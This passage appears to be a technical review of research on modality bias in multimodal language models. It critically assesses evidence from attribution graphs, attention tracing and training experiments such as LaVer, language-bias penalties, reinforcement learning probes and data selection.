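$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

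Here $x$ is the token's vector as it enters the MLP, and each number in $z$ is the activation of one unit, or feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what activates a feature, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that the feature adds to the output. Because few features are active at once, each tends to have a narrower meaning, such as "planet", than an MLP unit does.

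In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers in the language model of Gemma-3-4b-it. Each transcoder has 163,840 features and keeps only the 48 most active for each token. They used 144,000 text passages and 216,000 images with captions or questions, and training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

### Building the graph

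To draw a graph, researchers run the model on one prompt and record the active features and the attention weights. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, and the most likely next words. The graph also has error nodes, which hold the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's.

The researchers then fix the attention weights and a few scaling factors at their recorded values, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

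$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Mars" feature, the edge is 2. If the only other edge into "Mars" is −0.5, its input is 1.5. A node's incoming edges add up to its input in this way, apart from constant terms.

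The complete graph is too large to read. Yang and colleagues kept the nodes that accounted for 80% of the influence on the output and the edges that accounted for 98%, which usually left fewer than 2,000 features. A person then looked at the images and texts that most strongly activated each feature, labelled the feature, and merged features with similar roles into one node.

### From a picture of Mars to the word "Mars"

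One of their graphs shows how Gemma completed "This is the planet" with "Mars" after a picture of Mars. Gemma's vision encoder cuts the picture into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens, which are the graph's starting points. In the earlier layers, these tokens activate visual features, including one for planets in general. These features activate more specific ones, which lead to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. That joint feature contributes most to the output "Mars". Across their graphs, the researchers found such joint features only from about layer 20 onwards.

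The graph also has a side branch from the planet features to features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a visual association the model has learned.

To test the graph, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the features for Earth from a second graph. The later features and the output changed to Earth. They write that such experiments prove the circuits "causal and controllable", but they present only this patching result and give no success rate across many pictures. They ran the experiment with transcoders replacing the model's MLPs, so it tests the substitute more directly than the original. Activating features that promote "Earth" would produce "Earth" whether or not the model normally relies on them. Suppressing the Mars features alone, and making an equally large change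 to unrelated features, would be more informative.

### Six fingers

Another of their graphs concerns an error that looks like text dominance. Given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", Gemma answered 5. The picture itself, rather than the word "fingers", seems to have triggered the prior that a hand has five fingers, much as a baseball field suggested a glove in the experiment by Lan and colleagues. The graph has a direct path from the image tokens to a visual feature for a hand together with the number five, and from there to the output. If the picture did trigger the prior, giving more weight to the image would not correct the answer.

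The graph does not show why the model missed the sixth finger. Yang and colleagues found no feature for six in it, and they suggest that either the vision encoder failed to represent the extra finger or the model ignored it. The graph starts after the encoder, so it can't rule out the first explanation. They also describe features for "6" as suppressed, but the graph contains only active features, so a suppressed feature and one that nothing activated would both be absent. Researchers could investigate further by locating the features for six in a picture of six separate objects, then activating them while the model processes the image of the hand.

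### Correct and hallucinated answers

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, also studied Gemma-3-4b-it, using transcoders with 40,960 features per layer. Their graphs for captions linked descriptive words to a small number of image regions. They then showed the model unrelated photographs while asking questions that need no picture, such as "What is the capital of France?" The graphs for these questions showed almost no connection between the image and the answer.

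This is what an answer supported only by text should look like. The researchers also removed the image patches with the highest attribution scores as a check, and the answers' probabilities hardly changed. That check is weak, because removing any patches would have the same result if the answer doesn't depend on the picture. More importantly, ignoring the photograph is correct when the question is about the capital of France. A test of modality bias would need questions that the model should answer from the picture but that it answers from the text.

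Their study of hallucinations comes closer. They took 150 of Gemma's responses to HaloQuest, a benchmark for visual hallucinations, and used GPT-5's judgements to label 50 as correct and 100 as hallucinated. They then compared the shapes of the graphs:

| Average over responses | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens between the start of a path and the word | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activations | 3.75 | 3.71 |
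| Strongest feature's share of activation | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Nodes on a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers that a path spans | 32.3 | 32.3 |

The first three differences are statistically significant but small. The entropies, for instance, correspond to about 42 and 41 equally active features. A classifier using all five measures separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68. Random guessing should give 0.50, but the researchers' random baseline reached 0.55, which suggests that results from 150 responses can be noisy.

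The shorter paths in hallucinated responses might mean that fewer paths reached back to the image, which usually comes before the question. They might also reflect the length of the questions and answers. The comparison uses whole responses, so a hallucinated response with one invented object also includes many words that the picture supports. None of the five measures gives the image's share of the influence on a word, which would bear most directly on modality bias.

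### Measuring the image's share

Ameisen and colleagues provide the mathematics for such a measure. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If the matrix $A$ contains the results, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose an answer gets 40% of its input from a feature at the image's position and 60% from a feature at the question's position. The image-position feature draws entirely on image tokens, and the question-position feature draws half on image tokens and half on text tokens. The image's share is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. Counting only the last step would give 40%, the same mistake as treating attention to text tokens as reliance on text alone when those tokens already contain visual information.

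*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) did measure the text side's share of attribution, but in FLUX.1, a model that generates pictures from text by refining random noise in four steps. In graphs for 20 visual features, edges from the text side carried 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. An intervention supported this shift. Suppressing the text features for a cat removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two.

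They also traced a prior. When someone requests a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. In the graph for its visual feature "red", text features on the words "stop sign" pushed towards red and features for "white" pushed against it. The researchers suppressed features for eight requests of this kind, with 30 pictures per request, and an annotator judged the results without knowing which features they had suppressed:

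| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and three that tend to be active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Choosing features with the graph worked better than choosing them by their joint activity mostly because it ruined fewer objects. The difference in colour was not statistically significant. Three of the eight requests came from an earlier experiment in which the same graph features had already worked. Still, the comparison has the controls and success rates that the Mars experiment lacks, and a similar comparison could test whether suppressing the "hand means five" features makes an MLLM count correctly.

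### Errors, labels and single prompts

The transcoders that Damianos and colleagues trained left an average of 4.9% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. Even small errors build up over many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model without correcting the errors, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only about half of the test cases.

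Error nodes correct the totals in a graph, but they have no incoming edges, so the graph can't trace information that passed through them back to its source. If a graph traces 50% of the influence on a word to text and 20% to the image, and the other 30% ends at error nodes, the image's true share could be between 20% and 50%. The untraced share can be much larger. In one text example, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence back to the input with transcoders whose features can write to all later layers, but only 37% with a separate transcoder per layer, the design used in both Gemma studies.

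The errors may also differ between modalities. In FLUX.1, features accounted for 84% of the input to text-side targets but only 46% for image-side targets. If MLLMs are similar, their graphs would tend to understate the image's role, and a weak path from the image could be an artefact.

Labels are another source of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues sometimes added a small set of pictures related to the prompt, such as 30 sea otters, to clarify what a feature responds to. But if someone looks mainly at pictures of sea otters, a feature for wet fur may look like a feature for sea otters. If a picture of Mars activates a feature labelled "space shuttle", the feature might be for outer space instead. Damianos and colleagues found that over half of their features were active for 21 to 100 different tokens. Counting tokens is a strict test, since a feature for dogs should respond to both "dog" and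 "puppy". However, 45 features were active for all 2,413 tokens and can't have a specific meaning.

Each graph also explains only one prompt, while a bias is a tendency across many prompts. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an H100 to compute a graph, then 20 hours of processor time to find out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to. Only then could a person start grouping the features. They acknowledge that this manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features with less human labour.

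### Why a head attended to the text

Fixing the attention weights is the most serious limitation for studying modality bias. A graph with fixed weights can show that a head carried "balloon" from a question with a false premise to the answer, but not why the head attended to "balloon" instead of the kite in the picture. The theory that queries match text keys better than image keys is about why heads attend where they do, so such a graph can't test it.

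A graph can also miss the influence of text entirely. If a misleading hint works by drawing attention away from the image, there may be no edge from the hint to the answer, because the graph is built with the changed attention held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something similar happened when a language model had to form an acronym and one word of the name appeared to have little influence. They report many cases in which fixed attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

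Holding attention fixed is a standard simplification that predates transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) adopted it from earlier work, on the grounds that what a head moves is informative even without explaining why it attends where it does. Yang and colleagues state that they do the same but don't list it among their method's limitations. Damianos and colleagues don't discuss it. Mazur and colleagues state that their graphs don't explain why the model attends where it does.

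Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to fill this gap. The query and the key behind an attention score each come from a vector that is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$s \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j \,\big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big)$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and vector of a feature at the attending token, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the token it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Bias terms and reconstruction errors make up the rest of the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so they know which heads to examine.

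Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't match. Replacing "yellow" with "red" among the features that contribute to the queries changed where both kinds of heads attended and switched the answer from yes to no.

Other researchers have proposed different solutions, all for language models. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* includes replacement models that break attention into features as well, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) identifies the signals that make a head attend to a particular token without using a replacement model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025)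 reduces the number of heads to explain by training GPT-2 to attend to fewer tokens. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, down from more than forty.

One could apply the approach of Kamath and colleagues to modality bias by taking a head that attended to "balloon" and listing the feature pairs that contribute to its scores for that word and for the image tokens that show the kite. Both lists are necessary because the softmax depends on differences between scores. The word may have scored higher because the question strongly activated a matching feature, or because the kite's tokens lacked one. One could then change the relevant features only where the head computes its scores, to see whether this redirects its attention and corrects the answer. The method does not yet automatically find the features that keep a head from attending to other tokens, so a person would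 have to search for them among Gemma's 256 image tokens.

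## Tracing a bias in the trained model back to its training

Knowing why a head attended to "balloon" instead of the kite doesn't explain why training produced such a head. To find that out, researchers have to train models that differ in only one factor, such as the data or the loss (the error score that training reduces), then run the same bias test and draw the same plot for each one.

Measuring both the bias and the model's attention to the image helps test whether low attention caused the bias. If a new loss reduces the bias but leaves attention unchanged, it must have worked in some other way. If attention rises but the bias stays, low attention was not the cause. Repeating each training run also helps, because two runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different models.

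### Replacing an encoder

In *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, Miyanishi and Nguyen (2023) made an early comparison of this kind with VisualBERT, a small model that predates MLLMs. The model had to detect hateful memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. They compared 162 hateful memes with versions that had a harmless picture or a harmless caption, and combined attention weights with gradients to score links within the text, within the image and between the two. The scores favoured text, and did so even more when the researchers replaced VisualBERT's encoder with one pretrained only on text.

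This fits the idea that pretraining on text leaves a bias. But the swap also removed all of the encoder's earlier training on images, so the two versions differed in the amount of training as well as the kind. The researchers showed the result only in a plot and gave no accuracy for the altered model. If that model could barely classify memes, we could learn little from its scores about how a working model becomes biased.

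### Adding a loss for image tokens

Most MLLMs learn only by predicting the next piece of text. The loss is not computed on image tokens, so training improves their representations only as far as this helps predict the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute modality bias to this way of training in *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. In the deeper layers of their baseline models, image tokens became more and more alike, which they interpret as a loss of visual information.

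Their method, LaVer, gives the image tokens a loss of their own. It hides up to 5% of them at random. A slowly updated copy of the model, called the teacher, processes the complete picture, and the model has to predict the teacher's outputs at the hidden positions. The model could cheat by making all its image tokens alike, so LaVer adds a penalty. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of two image tokens in the model and $t_{ij}$ is their similarity in the teacher, the penalty is

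$$\sum_{i,j} \max(0,\; s_{ij} - t_{ij})^2$$

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 in the model and 0.6 in the teacher adds 0.09, while a pair that is less similar in the model than in the teacher adds nothing.

The researchers used these losses in the second of three training stages, with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model in the main tests. The baseline had the same data and the same frozen vision encoder. They then measured what share of attention the generated tokens gave to image tokens in each layer. The share was higher with LaVer for all three encoders they plotted, but they published only curves, without figures. The average score on 17 benchmarks also rose:

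| Version | SigLIP 2 encoder | CLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.72 | 50.58 |
| Baseline with LaVer's attention mask and position encoding | 56.43 | 51.99 |
| Full LaVer | 57.87 | 53.24 |
| Baseline with 2.5 times the second-stage data | 57.30 | 51.84 |

The second row serves as a control, because LaVer changes more than the loss. It also changes the attention mask so that image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, and it encodes their positions by row and column. Those changes account for about a third of the gain with SigLIP 2 and about half with CLIP. The new losses account for the rest, which is 1.44 points with SigLIP 2 and 1.25 with CLIP. The attention curves have no such control, so the higher attention to images could come partly from the new mask.

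Extra data can't explain the gain, since the teacher sees the same pictures. LaVer uses 18–25% more computation in the second stage, and the researchers did not give the baseline an equal increase. But the baseline still scored lower than LaVer with 2.5 times as much data in that stage, so the extra computation is probably not the main reason for the gain.

It is less clear which part of the new objective helped. With SigLIP 2, predicting hidden tokens without the penalty that keeps tokens from becoming alike lowered the average to 53.76, below the baseline, so direct visual supervision was harmful by itself. The researchers did not train a version with only the penalty, so the penalty might have produced much of the gain.

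The gains varied widely between benchmarks. With SigLIP 2, the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, rose from 536 to 639 out of 1,000, while accuracy on POPE rose only from 90.90% to 91.23%. The main text reports a gain of 6.72 points on MMVP, a test of visual details. The appendix lists that gain under ChartQA, a test of reading charts, and lists a gain of only 1.33 points for MMVP. The appendix is probably right, because MMVP has 300 questions and no whole number of correct answers out of 300 gives the reported 43.52%.

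LaVer is good evidence that an objective for image tokens can improve a model's use of images. But like MaLoRA's fine-tuning, it lacks a test in which text and image conflict, so we don't know whether the bias fell, let alone whether predicting only text had caused it.

### Penalising what the model learns from text alone

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, made a smaller change to the objective. They first followed LLaVA-1.5-7B through instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from questions with sample answers. For a sample answer $y$, a question $x$ and an image $v$, they recorded how far the answer's log-probability had risen with and without the image:

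$$R = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, v)}, \qquad B = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

The two curves were nearly identical. Chen and Li call this strong evidence that the improvement came from text, and they define $B$ as the language bias.

This definition is too broad. Suppose the answer's log-probability is −60 with the image and −80 without it, and training raises both by 30. The image adds 20 both before and after training. Training could have this effect by teaching the model the usual length and style of an answer, without making it rely less on the image. Identical curves therefore show that tuning didn't increase the image's benefit, but not that tuning reduced it. The evidence is stronger for preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. There, $B$ rose more than $R$ for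 the preferred answers, so the image's benefit shrank.

Chen and Li then added $|B|$ to the instruction-tuning loss with a very small weight, keeping the model and data the same. This isolates the effect of the objective better than LaVer does. The effects were small. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 37.2% on MMMU and fell from 66.2% to 65.9% on SEED-Image, a general test of image understanding. Most other changes were under a point. A stronger penalty during preference training reduced the rate of hallucinated answers by 27% on one benchmark, but this is relative to the model before preference training, so the preference data may account for part of the reduction.

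The plot of attention to the image covers a single description of a skiing picture. It shows more attention with the penalty, but one example can't establish that the penalty generally increases attention to the image.

### Learning from rewards

Training can also change how a model uses pictures even when no training loss is computed on image tokens. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at a task more likely. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes, playing a card game, solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and searching for objects in a simulated home. The success rate on the frozen lake rose from 15.62% to 78.13%.

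Separate questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contained, tested whether the model had also become better at using pictures. Accuracy rose in all four settings, by up to about 11 points. It did not rise in models that had learned to imitate expert moves instead.

The researchers separated perception from use with probes, small classifiers trained to recover the answer from a model's internal vectors. They fitted one to the vision encoder's output and two to layers of the language model, at 11 points during training. The probes' accuracies were:

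| Source of the vectors | Frozen lake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 65.56–68.89% throughout | 20.71–23.57% throughout |
| Middle layer | 80.56% → 91.67% | 47.86% → 63.57% |
| Last layer | 80.56% → 85.56% | 46.43% → 60.71% |

They conclude that reinforcement learning improved the language model's use of visual information but barely changed perception. The encoder's flat probe results support this, but a probe measures how easily a classifier can extract information, not how much there is. The middle layer's probe did better than the encoder's from the start, even though the picture reaches the language model only through the encoder. The encoder's output must therefore have contained information that its own probe missed. The listed training settings also don't show whether the encoder was frozen. If it was, its probe results would have stayed flat whatever the model learned.

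There is better evidence that the model was failing to use information it had encoded. Before training, it counted the holes correctly only 28.89% of the time, although a probe could recover the number from its middle layer in 80.56% of cases.

Attention changed very little. The relative attention per token (RAPT) rose from 0.3397 to 0.3578 for the image and fell from 2.6979 to 2.6600 for text. RAPT averages 1 over all tokens, so the image's share of attention must have risen from about 24.5% to 25.8%.

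The researchers then tested whether more attention to the image would help the untrained model. They added a constant to the image tokens' attention scores in the second half of the layers:

| Tokens boosted | Frozen lake | Card game | Sokoban | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.89% | 82.22% | 25.00% | 78.75% |
| Image | 33.89% | 83.33% | 27.86% | 80.50% |
| Text | 23.33% | 77.78% | 24.29% | 78.75% |

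Boosting the text is a useful control because it shows that the gain doesn't come from just any change to the attention scores. But on the stated test sets, the image boost produced only nine more correct answers on the frozen lake, two in the card game and four in Sokoban. In a stronger version, the researchers let training determine the size of the boost, which raised the image's RAPT in Sokoban from 0.411 to 0.632, about twelve times the change they reported for reinforcement learning. More attention to the image can help, but reinforcement learning achieved its gains with a much smaller overall shift. It probably also changed which heads attended to the image or what later layers did with the result.

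The comparison with imitation doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective either. Reinforcement learning used about 19,200 of the model's own attempts in most settings, while imitation used 2,400 expert examples four times each. The model's attempts included failures, so the two methods differed in their data as well as their objective. Zhang and colleagues also reported probe and attention results only for reinforcement learning. If attention to the image rose just as much under imitation, that rise could not explain why only one method improved the answers.

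Counting holes tests whether a model uses a picture, but the task has no competing text. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* comes closer to testing bias because it keeps the picture fixed and varies how much the question reveals. It reports that reinforcement learning reduced reliance on the text, even on questions unlike those used in training.

### Changing the data

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, suggest that language bias comes from training examples that a model can answer without the picture. They score each example by how much the image lowers the loss on the answer $A$ to a question $Q$:

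$$\mathrm{VIG} = \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q) - \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q, I)$$

A blurred picture stands in for the missing image $I$. The answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl" scored 0.923 with a matching picture and −0.520 with a picture of a dog. Single words are also scored, and in the training data one occurrence of "black" scored 6.08 and one of "the" scored 0.03. The researchers then trained only on the highest-scoring examples and, within those, on the highest-scoring tokens. They report better use of images and less language bias than with the full data.

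Selecting training examples by score changes both the amount and the kind of data. Training on a random selection of the same size would separate the two effects. The score also depends on the model that computes it. Many questions in GQA had negative scores, although LXMERT lost 19 points on GQA when Hessel and Lee removed its interactions between image and text. A low score may mean that the model can't yet use the picture, in which case the method discards examples the model could have learned from. More visual data doesn't always help. Sim and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on specially constructed examples did not improve a model's understanding of size and position.

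In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025), Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues varied the data more precisely, though not in MLLMs. Their models had a separate encoder for each modality and a shared network that combined the encoders' outputs. The main tests used hospital records to predict death and readmission. According to their theory, a neuron in the shared network may carry useful information from one modality together with noise from another. Training then can't keep the useful information without the noise, and the noisy modality loses its influence.

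To test this, they added random noise to the weakest modality during training, at rates from 5% to 50%. Existing methods did notably worse as the noise increased. Models whose encoders had been trained to separate useful information from noise were more robust. Studies of MLLMs could also vary a single property of the data in steps, for example by blurring the training pictures to different degrees and measuring text bias at each level.

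They also trained the neglected modality's encoder in two ways, either only through the shared network or with its own prediction loss as well. The version with its own loss predicted the outcome better, as expected, because it had trained on that task. More informatively, its advantage grew with the number of modalities, as the theory predicts. This resembles LaVer's argument that a modality needs direct supervision, but these models did not start from a pretrained language model.

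### Which causes have a controlled test

Of the three causes that Zheng and colleagues proposed, the training objective has the best support, because Chen and Li changed only one term in the loss and LaVer's experiments include a control for its other changes. Lee and Hwang tested unbalanced data directly, but their test needs a comparison with randomly selected data to separate the effect of the data's content from that of its quantity. Neither cause has yet been tested with the complete comparison, which would run a conflict test and measure attention over many examples for each version of the model.

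The idea that modalities learn at different speeds is supported here only by its plausibility. Chaudhuri and colleagues mentioned it as a conjecture by earlier researchers and did not vary the speed themselves. One could vary it in an MLLM by changing how fast the projector learns relative to the language model.

The third cause, a language component too strong for the vision component, is also untested, although Li and colleagues have trained suitable models. Their baselines include language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all with the same vision encoder and training data. With SigLIP 2, LaVer improved their average scores by 2.42, 2.07 and 2.15 points, so its benefit did not grow with the language model. Testing the three baselines on questions where text and image conflict would show whether the bias grows with the language model.
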